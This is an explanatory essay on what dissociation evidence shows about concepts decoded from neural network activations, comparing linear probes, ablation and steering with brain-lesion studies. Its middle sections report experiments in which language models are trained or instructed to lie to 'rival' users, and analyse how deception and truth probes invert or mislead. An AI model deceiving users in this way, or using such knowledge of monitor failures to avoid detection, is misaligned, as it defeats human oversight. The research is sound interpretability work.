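# What dissociation evidence can and cannot prove about concepts decoded from neural network activations

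## Probes, brain lesions and the inference from things coming apart

A dissociation occurs when performance on one task is impaired while performance on another is intact or less impaired. Since the 1950s, neuropsychologists have used dissociations in brain-injured patients as evidence about how the healthy mind is organised. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, now argue similarly. They train a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's internal activity, find that the classifier still tracks the concept when its usual correlation with something else is reversed, and conclude that the network represents the concept.

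Some papers on language models cite neuropsychology directly. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a "double dissociation" inside a language model and cite the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the idea in 1955. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice for the inference that two functions depend on separate parts of a system if one kind of damage impairs the first function and another kind impairs the second. Whether this inference is sound depends on what the instruments in each field measure.

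### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token position. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

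A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts a label. To build one, a researcher collects examples with known labels, runs them through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits the classifier to the labels. The model's own weights do not change. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, do this for the truth of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They read the activation at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence, subtract the average activation μ of the training set, and fit a logistic probe:

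p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation and w, the probe's direction, is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in h. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ converts the sum into a probability. An activation scores high if it lies far from the average in the direction of w, and moving it at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

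Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096 and training produced w = (2, −1). If a sentence's activation is (1.5, 1) after the average is subtracted, its score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the probe classifies the sentence as true. A sentence at (0.5, 2) scores −1, which gives a probability of about 0.27.

The usual measure of how well a probe sorts examples is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three true sentences score 2, 1 and −1 and two false ones score 0 and −2, the true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score in the example changes the AUROC to 1/6.

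An AUROC of 0 therefore means that a probe ranks the examples perfectly but in the wrong order, whereas an AUROC of 0.5 means that its ranking is no better than chance. Poulis and colleagues' probe for plain sentences about cities was close to perfect on those sentences from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

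A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe with enough adjustable weights can fit even random labels. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend a control task, which involves training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the probes reached 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 95% would show little about the network.

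### Ablation and steering

Probing only reads the network. To learn whether the network depends on what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Ablation means removing or silencing something, which may be a whole component or a single direction. To ablate a direction w, one subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example, (1.5, 1) has a score of 2 and w has a squared length of 5. The subtraction removes 2/5 of w = (2, −1) and leaves (0.7, 1.4), which scores 0. Steering instead adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. With v = w and α = 1, (1.5, 1) becomes (3.5, 0) and the score rises from 2 to 7.

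In both cases, the arithmetic guarantees that the probe's score will change, so the informative measurement is whether the model's answers change too. A third technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures whether the second run's output shifts towards the first run's.

If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the information, since a second copy may exist elsewhere. A change in the output may come from disturbing other things that share the direction. The result also depends on the strength of the edit, and raw values of α are not comparable across models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used α = 60 in one model and α = 2 in another to get a push of about the same size relative to a typical activation.

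### What neuropsychologists infer from a spared ability

A patient known as HM had parts of the medial temporal lobe surgically removed from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form long-term memories of new events, though he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies uses HM's case and that of another patient, KF, to illustrate reasoning from dissociations.

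In the 1960s the dominant model of memory was hierarchical, with new material reaching long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM fitted this model because his surgery had removed something that only long-term memory needs. KF, whom Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied after a severe head injury, did not fit it. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. He should not have been able to do so if everything had to pass through the short-term store. Shallice later recalled that he first told Warrington the finding was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases shifted support towards a model in which material can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for digits and words.

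Drawing a conclusion about the normal mind from these patients requires three assumptions, which Davies sets out. The first is that the mind consists of modules. The second, called subtractivity, is that damage can delete or impair a module but does not add new ones or rearrange the rest. The third is that all healthy people share the same arrangement of modules, so that HM and KF can provide evidence about the same system.

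A "module" here is a somewhat independent component of the mind, in the way that an amplifier is a component of a stereo system. It need not have all the marks that the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed for modules in 1983, and a claim that two modules are separate does not depend on where in the brain either of them sits. The scores of HM and KF do not entail that there are two routes into memory. Davies argues that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, work by inference to the best explanation. On this view, a dissociation is valuable because it makes one theory a better explanation than its rivals, and it can lose that value when someone thinks of a new rival.

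### Where the comparison with networks holds

In interpretability, a model under some condition (a prompt, a dataset or an edit to the activations) corresponds to the patient. Ablation or steering corresponds to the lesion, and a readout, meaning any score taken from the network, corresponds to the task.

A network is in some respects a better subject for lesion studies than a human patient, because an experimenter can damage it at a known place and to a known degree, undo the damage, and compare it with the intact network. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in chosen parts of five small language models, making 2,528 lesions in all. They scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Every symptom on their list appeared, but mostly in proportions unlike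 those of human patients. They treat each lesion as a stress test and do not infer a component's normal function from it, because zeroing weights can put a network into states unlike any that arose in training.

The assumption of subtractivity is less secure. When an experimenter ablates some attention heads in a language model (the components that carry information between token positions), later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare this with a finding in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. In both systems, the measured effect reflects both what the part did and how the rest of the system responded to losing it.

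An experimenter can also search for a lesion that produces a chosen deficit, which no neurologist can do. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports searches for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble a type of aphasia. Searches on two tasks found overlapping sets of heads, but a lesion found on one task rarely produced the same aphasia on the other. A lesion that causes a deficit only on the task used to find it is poor evidence that the removed heads have a general function.

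The analogy between lesion studies and probing is weakest where it compares a patient's tasks with a probe's readouts. KF uses his own memory when he tries to repeat digits, whereas a researcher computes a probe's score from the network's activations, using weights that are not part of the network. The probe is a measuring instrument, so when its readout disagrees with the network's answers, the probe may be at fault.

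### Three kinds of result under one name

A single probe can show a dissociation between two labels in a dataset without any damage to the network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials, where a probe's score cannot agree with both. In a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that was trained with rewards to play the game, a probe fitted on ally trials to predict the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 for that bit on rival trials, which means it ranked those trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer.

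In other studies, two readouts diverge. Shi wrote moral questions that appealed either to a rule or to consequences, and balanced them so that each framing went equally often with "permissible" and "impermissible" as the correct judgment. One probe learned the framing and another learned the judgment. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's scores correlated at 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with judgment, and the second's at 0.02 with framing and 0.86 with judgment. Shi calls this a double dissociation. The results have the same crossed pattern, but no ability was lost, and the two labels were uncorrelated because the dataset was built that way. One of the two readouts can also be the model's own answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes prompts whose evidence contradicts common sense. A readout from the model's hidden states still matched the evidence, while its yes-or-no answers defaulted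 to a weak or misleading response.

Results from interventions most closely resemble those that neuropsychologists get from brain lesions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) steered models along a direction for sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement intended to please the user. Sycophantic agreement changed, while genuine agreement stayed almost the same and praise did not change. Palit and colleagues traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B fed a probe for toxic language and which fed the model's choice of next token, then ablated them. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the model's next tokens. Removing those that fed only the token choice changed every next token but barely changed the probe's score, to 101.8. Each removal damaged one task and spared the other, although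 one of the two "tasks" was a probe's score.

### Four conclusions

Researchers draw four different conclusions from such results: that the activations contain information about a concept, that two things vary separately, that the model uses what the probe decodes, and that the probe decodes truth. Sentences about cities show how much these conclusions differ.

The easiest claim to establish is that a distinction is present in the activations. When Poulis and colleagues' probe at layer 4 separates "The city of Paris is in France" from false sentences of the same form, the activations at that layer must carry something that distinguishes them. Barez and colleagues list showing that a distinction is present among the proper uses of a probe.

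A probe's score may not separate truth from related properties. A sentence without negation that places a city in a country is true exactly when it names the right country. A negated sentence can name the right country and still be false, as in "The city of Paris is not in France". A score that tracked only whether the city and country matched, ignoring the word "not", would therefore rank negated sentences exactly backwards. Probes from early layers ranked them this way, while probes from the middle layers ranked both kinds of sentence correctly. Testing only sentences without negation would not have distinguished the two sets of probes.

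Even a probe that passes such a test may read something the model never uses. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of a conversation partner who never states it. A probe distinguished four levels of expertise most accurately at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. They then added the difference between the activations for two partners of unequal expertise at layer 8. This moved a readout at the last layer only 1% as far as a real change of partner would have. The same edit at layer 36 moved it 86% as far. That readout was itself a probe, at a depth where expertise was barely decodable, so the effect on the model's next-token predictions is better evidence. Edits in late layers changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while edits at layer 8 changed almost none. The study covers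 one model and 28 synthetic conversations, but it is a clear case of information being easy to decode at a layer where the model hardly uses it.

Truth probes show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the direction of a probe for true and false statements into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few reusable directions. They instructed the model, again Gemma-2-9B, to answer deceptively. Ablating features that mattered to the probe but little to the model's answer reversed 6% of its true-or-false answers. Ablating features that mattered to both reversed between 13% and 27%, and ablating random features reversed 1%.

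*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) also found the reverse mismatch. In a vision model that counts objects, middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. Whether a model uses a concept therefore has to be tested separately from whether the concept is present, and higher probe accuracy does not help establish use.

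Showing that a model uses a direction does not establish which concept the direction represents. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and plausible if its conclusion is easy to believe. Arguments often have both properties, but they can have one without the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that steering along a plausibility direction changes models' judgments of validity, and that steering along a validity direction changes their judgments of plausibility. Both effects were strong in nearly every model tested. If someone had mislabeled the plausibility direction "validity", this causal test would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

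Whether a probe detects truth is a separate question from whether the model uses what the probe detects. A probe could detect truth at a layer even if no later computation uses that information, and a model could rely heavily on a direction that represents something merely similar to truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple statements generalize to logical combinations of statements and to question answering. However, it does not test whether models use these directions, and it acknowledges that the probes may measure something other than truth.

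## Association: when two concepts never separate in the training data

If truth and some other property always occur together in a probe's training data, the probe may have learned either one. Neuropsychologists faced a similar difficulty with patients who lose two abilities at once. Such an association of deficits suggests that both abilities depend on one damaged component, but it can also occur when two components with unrelated jobs lie so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also damages the other. Davies cites the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, who in 1985 called associations of this kind "uninteresting to cognitive psychology".

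### Deficits that occur together

In the 1920s the Austrian neurologist Josef Gerstmann described patients who had trouble calculating, writing by hand, telling left from right and recognising their own fingers. He argued that all four deficits came from the loss of a single function. Rusconi, Pinel and colleagues (2009), in *A Disconnection Account of Gerstmann Syndrome*, looked for that function in five healthy volunteers. Each volunteer performed four tasks in a brain scanner, one for each ability, and four control tasks that made similar demands without requiring that ability. A patch of cortex that served all four abilities should have been active in all four tasks. But the four patterns of activity did not overlap significantly in any volunteer's left parietal lobe, where Gerstmann had placed the damage.

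The researchers then traced the nerve fibres from the active areas. In every volunteer, fibres for all four tasks passed through a small region of white matter beneath the cortex. The region matched the lesion site in a well-documented patient who had Gerstmann's four deficits and little else. A small injury there could cut four separate pathways at once, in which case the link between the deficits is "not functional but structural".

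A study of five volunteers that found no overlap does not exclude a shared function that the scanner missed. A later review, Rusconi, Pinel and colleagues (2010), *The enigma of Gerstmann's syndrome revisited*, nevertheless judged it very unlikely that damage to one population of cortical neurons explains all four symptoms. Bertagnoli, Beccherle and colleagues (2025), in *Gerstmann's Syndrome and Limb Apraxia*, argue instead for a single syndrome based in one network of frontal and parietal areas. They describe a 62-year-old man who had all four deficits two months after a stroke and still had them at four months. He also had limb apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out gestures, which they allow may have arisen because his large lesion hit neighbouring networks. His case does not rule out the same explanation for the other four deficits.

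A single patient who has one deficit without the other can weaken the case that the two share a cause. Semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of what words mean, often comes with surface dyslexia, in which people read irregular words as if they were regular, pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Some researchers conclude that reading irregular words accurately depends on knowing their meanings. Coltheart and colleagues think the link is only anatomical. *Semantic Dementia without Surface Dyslexia in Spanish* (Wilson and Martínez-Cuitiño, 2012) reports a patient, M.B., who reads irregular loan words correctly although he barely understands them. Defenders of the causal link reply that healthy readers differ in how much they rely on meaning, so such patients may never have relied on it much. Coltheart calls this circular, and Davies notes there may be no independent evidence of how a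 patient read before falling ill.

Sometimes a sample includes no patient who could break an association. To locate a function, researchers often divide brain scans into small cubes, called voxels, and test whether damage at each voxel is associated with a deficit in that function. But strokes follow the blood vessels, so they repeatedly damage the same groups of voxels together. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, illustrate the resulting errors with 581 stroke lesions. They chose a voxel, assumed that a deficit occurs exactly when a lesion hits it, and ran the standard analysis to see where it would place the function. When they repeated this across the brain, the errors tended to follow the branches of the arteries. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, had already traced such errors to correlations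 in natural patterns of damage.

Adding more patients does not remove the error, because the new lesions have the same shapes. Analyzing many voxels together can correct for partial overlap if there is enough data. But if every lesion that hits one voxel also hits another, the two voxels are what Xu and colleagues call "indissociable".

When two labels always match in a dataset, someone training probes can usually write new examples in which they differ. A neurologist studying two voxels that have always been damaged together can only wait for a stroke that spares one of them.

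### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu uses the term perfect aliasing for two candidate labels that agree on every example in a probe's training data. In the ally-and-rival game, the prompt might state that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value and supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model answers with one letter. Both the pair of letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial. Each trial has four labels, shown here for a flag of 1 and the code just given:

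| Label | Definition | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The secret bit for an ally, its opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | 0 if the prescribed letter is the alphabetically earlier of the two, 1 if it is the later | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Model's answer | The model's actual letter, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

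The rules of the game determine the prescribed answer, so it stays the same even when the model breaks them. The code linking answers to letters changes so that the prescribed answer isn't tied to a particular letter. If the code were fixed, a probe could succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to produce.

Suppose one researcher trains a probe on activations from ally trials to predict the truth, and another trains one on the same activations to predict the prescribed answer. Their labels are the same list of 0s and 1s, so the same fitting procedure gives both probes the same weights. Testing on more ally trials, however many, can't show which description of the probe is right, because truth and the prescribed answer agree on those too.

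The two names lead to different predictions only on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always 1 minus the truth. Let s(x) be the probe's score on trial x. Draw one rival trial at random from those whose secret bit is 1 and call it x₁, and draw another from those whose bit is 0 and call it x₀. Counting ties as one half, the AUROC for truth is

A(truth) = P(s(x₁) > s(x₀))

When the label is the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials whose secret bit is 0. The AUROC is then

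A(prescribed) = P(s(x₀) > s(x₁))

Either x₁ has the higher score, or x₀ does, or they tie, so

A(truth) + A(prescribed) = 1

The ally-fitted probe that had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials therefore had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu found that the two values summed to one, within rounding error, in all 751 combinations of model set-up and layer that he checked. The labels alone guarantee this result, so the check tests only whether the code works.

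The sentences about cities have the same structure. A plain sentence is true exactly when its city and country match, so a probe trained only on plain sentences is both a truth probe and a match probe. On negated sentences, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for match must also sum to one.

Jayabahu argues that a below-chance score alone cannot show that a model has lost the information a probe is meant to detect. An AUROC of 0.006 shows that the information is still there, because the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse. Readers who take the name "truth probe" for granted may instead read a below-chance score as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu cites two below-chance results for deception probes from 2026. Taufeeque and colleagues report a mean of 0.376 for models trained with verifiable rewards, and Natarajan and colleagues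 report 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. He does not claim that perfect aliasing caused either result.

### Training on both roles

The remedy is to include rival trials in the probe's training data, labeled with the secret bit. In each run, Jayabahu collected 1,000 trials and kept 30% for testing. He trained the ally-fitted probes on the roughly 350 ally trials in the training portion and the mixed-fitted probes on all 700. He read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and scored both kinds of probe on about 150 held-out rival trials.

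In three separately trained versions of Gemma-2-9B that answered every rival falsely, the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006, while the mixed-fitted probes all had an AUROC of 1.000. The table gives these results and some of the others, all from the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted AUROC for truth | Mixed-fitted AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
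| Gemma-2-9B, trained (mean of three) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always answers 1 to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, always answers 0 to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models tell allies the truth but give every rival the same answer. Since the secret bit is 0 about half the time, that answer is false about half the time. Their overall deception rate therefore makes them look only partly trained to deceive. Jayabahu discovered the constant answer only by splitting the results by the true bit, and he recommends this check to anyone who reports a deception rate.

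The ally-fitted probes for these two models did not invert. The prescribed answer on rival trials was still the opposite of the truth, so the two AUROCs still summed to one, but the AUROC for truth was larger. One plausible explanation is that these models never learned to work out the opposite of the bit, so their activations contained little information about the prescribed answer. Whatever the reason, identical training labels do not determine how a probe will behave where the labels differ.

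The results from different layers support the same conclusion. In one of the trained Gemma models, the ally-fitted probe followed the truth in earlier layers, but its AUROC for truth fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The two labels agreed on every ally trial at every layer, so the change must come from the activations. Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024. They fitted probes in contexts where a model answered truthfully and tested them where it did not. Probes from middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while probes from later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

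The rate of deception also does not predict which probes invert. One version of Mistral-7B, instructed to deceive, lied to every rival, yet its probe fitted on ally data had an AUROC of 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it had not really learned the game. In every recorded case where a model told the truth to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals, the final-layer probe inverted, with an AUROC of at most 0.056.

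Mixed fitting both added rival trials and doubled the number of examples. Extra ally trials could not have separated the labels, but Jayabahu did not test whether 350 mixed trials would have been enough. The comparison shows that a linear probe can recover the bit from the final layer, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

### Truth as an exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. If an ally counts as 0 and a rival as 1, truth in this game is the exclusive-or of role and prescribed answer:

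| Role | Prescribed answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ally) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (ally) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (rival) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (rival) | 1 | 0 |

This matters because a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or from its two ingredients. Suppose that the activations contained only the role r and the prescribed answer a, each along its own direction. The score of any linear probe would then have the form

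s = u·a + v·r + c

On ally trials, truth equals a, so u must be positive for trials with a true bit of 1 to score higher. On rival trials, truth is the opposite of a, so u must be negative. No single value of u works for both. Changing v does not help, because it shifts all rival scores equally and does not change their order.

A probe that ranks both roles correctly must therefore read something besides role and prescribed answer, such as the bit itself or a feature the network computes nonlinearly from role and prescribed answer. Jayabahu fitted the mixed probes to truth on both roles, so their AUROC of 1.000 is hard to explain by role and prescribed answer alone.

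The AUROC of 1.000 comes only from rival trials, where a prescribed-answer probe with its sign reversed would score just as well. Scores on held-out ally trials would reveal such a probe, but Jayabahu did not keep them. He did compare the directions of the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted probes, and one is not the reverse of the other. The cosine of the angle between them was between 0.53 and 0.59 in the final layers of four trained models, whereas opposite directions would give −1.

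### When no labelled lies are available

Mixed fitting needs examples in which the model deceives and the researcher knows the truth. Someone who monitors a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have none. Some published deception probes use a substitute label: whether the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with actual lying. If the two instructions are equally common, and the deceptive one really does call for a lie, the rate of agreement is

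γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. A model that always obeys has γ = 1, which is perfect aliasing. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ = ½ (0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of trials are the ones that can show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie.

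Jayabahu tried this on Gemma-2-9B with five wordings of the instructions, training a probe on four to detect the deceptive instruction and testing it on the fifth. He then checked whether the probe scored lies above truthful answers within the trials that had the deceptive instruction. Only two wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers. At the final layer, the probe ranked lies slightly above truthful answers for one of these wordings (AUROC 0.607) and far below them for the other (0.080).

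### Refitted and frozen probes

When comparing prompts or models, a researcher can fit a new probe for each condition or use one frozen probe throughout, and the two methods can give very different results.

Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals. He used one wording as a reference and compared the other 14 with it. When he scored the rival trials with the probe from the reference wording, the AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, and no wording produced an inversion. When he instead fitted a new probe to the ally trials for each wording, the AUROCs on the same rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which could be mistaken for evidence that some wordings reverse the way the model represents truth.

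The largest gap occurred with the most forceful wording, which told the model to lie to rivals on every request without exception. The new probe and the frozen one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The model, trials and activations were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the probes. This is an example of perfect aliasing, because the two directions fit the ally trials equally well but rank the rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

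Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain the spread either. The model deceived rivals at almost the same rate under two of the wordings (80.3% and 80.5%), yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe's performance can stay steady even when the activations change. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 wordings moved the activations further from those of the reference wording on rival trials than on ally trials. A frozen probe can also fail when a new probe would still separate the labels. Jayabahu took a mixed-fitted probe from the game in which the prompt states the bit and applied it to a version in which the model has to work the bit out. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes fitted to the new version reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results before concluding that a representation has changed, since freezing tests whether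 the old direction still separates the labels and refitting tests whether a new one can.

### What the recovered bit may be

In the main experiments, the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit at the last layer may therefore be detecting a copy of the input that the network has carried forward, rather than a belief about what is true. Jayabahu considers this the most important limitation of his positive result.

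He therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. The prompt might give the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21, and define the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. The bit is then 0. Other trials reverse the rule or swap the lengths. The bit is thus the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which way the rule runs, so a linear probe can't compute it from those two facts alone.

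When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive, a mixed-fitted probe could decode a stated bit by layer 4 but did no better than chance on an inferred bit up to layer 16. By layer 24, its AUROC on the inferred bit was 1.000. Separate probes already decoded both underlying facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16. The delay is good evidence that the probe was not reading a copied token, and it suggests that the network combined the two facts between layers 16 and 24. However, this model deceived only 54.5% of rivals and answered only 73.3% of allies correctly. None of the models tested deceived reliably about a bit it had to infer.

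It is still unsettled whether the models use the recovered bit. When Jayabahu ablated the fitted direction, the model's answers hardly changed. But a new probe could still read the bit perfectly afterward, so the model may have been able to read it too.

He also steered the instructed Gemma model by adding each probe's direction at layer 32, in the version with a stated bit, and counted truthful answers on rival trials where the bit was 1. Over a range of strengths, the mixed-fitted direction moved the rate of truthful answers between 0.365 and 0.524, while the ally-fitted direction moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. More surprisingly, then, the direction that was better for reading the truth had less influence on the model's answers. Even the larger effect does not show that the model uses a representation of truth, because adding the same vector on every trial may simply have made the model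 more likely to answer 1, whatever the bit was.

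## Single dissociations and resource artefacts

When damage impairs one ability and spares another, the two may depend on different parts of the system, or the impaired one may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists recognised this problem early, and it also arises whenever a probe decodes one label well and another badly.

### One ability impaired, another spared

A single dissociation occurs when a change lowers performance on one task but leaves another intact or lowers it less. In a patient the change is brain damage, while in a network it may be an ablation, added noise or a move from one layer to another.

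Calling an ability "intact" requires a criterion. Suppose clinicians count a score as normal if it lies within two standard deviations of the healthy average. A patient who scores 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on another then counts as having one normal ability and one impaired ability, although the two scores hardly differ. Davies therefore adopts a proposal by the psychologist John Crawford and colleagues to also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores.

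Even a large and reliable difference in performance need not mean that there are two systems. Davies quotes an example from Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding, so a single damaged reading system would fail on them first, and there is no need to infer separate subsystems for common and rare words.

The psychologist Karl Lashley described a similar case in 1930. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, whichever part they lost, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would show a clear dissociation between the mazes, even though neither maze had its own area of cortex. Teuber had such cases in mind when he argued for double dissociations. He wrote that if temporal lobe damage impairs visual discrimination but spares discrimination by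 touch, vision may merely be more vulnerable to damage there.

### Performance/resource curves

Shallice calls a dissociation of this kind a resource artefact. The explanation assumes that a component of the mind has some resource, that damage reduces this resource, and that performance never improves as the resource shrinks. A performance/resource curve plots the score on a task against the amount of resource left. Two tasks can have different curves even if the same component performs both.

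Let the resource r run from 0, when the component is destroyed, to 1, when it is intact. Suppose an easy task needs only half of the resource for a perfect score and a hard task needs all of it:

easy(r) = min(1, 2r)

hard(r) = r

| Resource left | Easy task | Hard task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
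| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, performance on the easy task is still perfect, but the score on the hard task has halved. A researcher who saw only this patient might propose a separate module for the hard task. If the resource then fell to 0.25, the easy task would lose 0.5 and the hard task only 0.25, so the new damage would seem to affect the easy task selectively. Which task seems more vulnerable therefore depends on how severe the damage already is.

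These curves never put the score on the hard task above the score on the easy one, so a patient who did well on the hard task and badly on the easy one would refute them.

### What a network can run short of

A network has no single obvious resource. For this argument, anything counts as a resource if two tasks need different amounts of it and having less of it never improves performance on either.

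One candidate resource is the number of computational steps. Layers run in a fixed order, so a property that takes several steps to compute can appear only in later layers. At a middle layer, a probe may read a one-step property perfectly and a two-step property no better than chance, which could wrongly suggest that the network represents only the simpler property. The stated and inferred bits in Jayabahu's game differed in this way. Probing every layer exposes the mistake, and comparing tasks that need the same number of steps avoids it.

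Noise can also affect two readouts unequally. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests a probe that predicts how well a model will do on six benchmarks. Random noise in the weights of OLMo3-7B cut its overall benchmark score from 0.498 to 0.459, and noise twice as strong cut it to 0.292. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.776 and then 0.760. The noise reached every weight and the two measures have different scales, so the smaller drop in AUROC does not show that the noise damaged the model's abilities and spared its representations. A fair comparison needs many noise levels to test whether a single declining signal would produce both curves.

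Lesions of the same size can do different amounts of damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) ablates parts of language models and measures how well their activations still predict human brain activity. Ablating the core parameters made the models extremely bad at predicting text, so the poorer match to the brain may partly reflect general damage. The paper recommends varying lesion size and comparing lesions that degrade language modelling equally.

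The scale of measurement can also produce a dissociation. In the worked example, the easy task stays at its ceiling until half the resource is gone, so its score does not reflect that loss. Roll and colleagues had the same difficulty when they moved from models with about 1 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. Lesions of a single layer no longer produced detectable symptoms, whichever component they hit. When the researchers lesioned several layers at once, damage to attention again had different effects from damage to the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately. At 25% severity, damage to one feed-forward component caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, against 2% for one attention component. Stronger lesions or harder test items can move scores away from the ends of their scales, where differences disappear.

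### Probe capacity and control tasks

A probe has its own resources, namely adjustable weights and training examples. If a network encodes one property along a direction and another nonlinearly, a linear probe will find only the first. A larger probe may find both, but it may also learn an association the network never computed.

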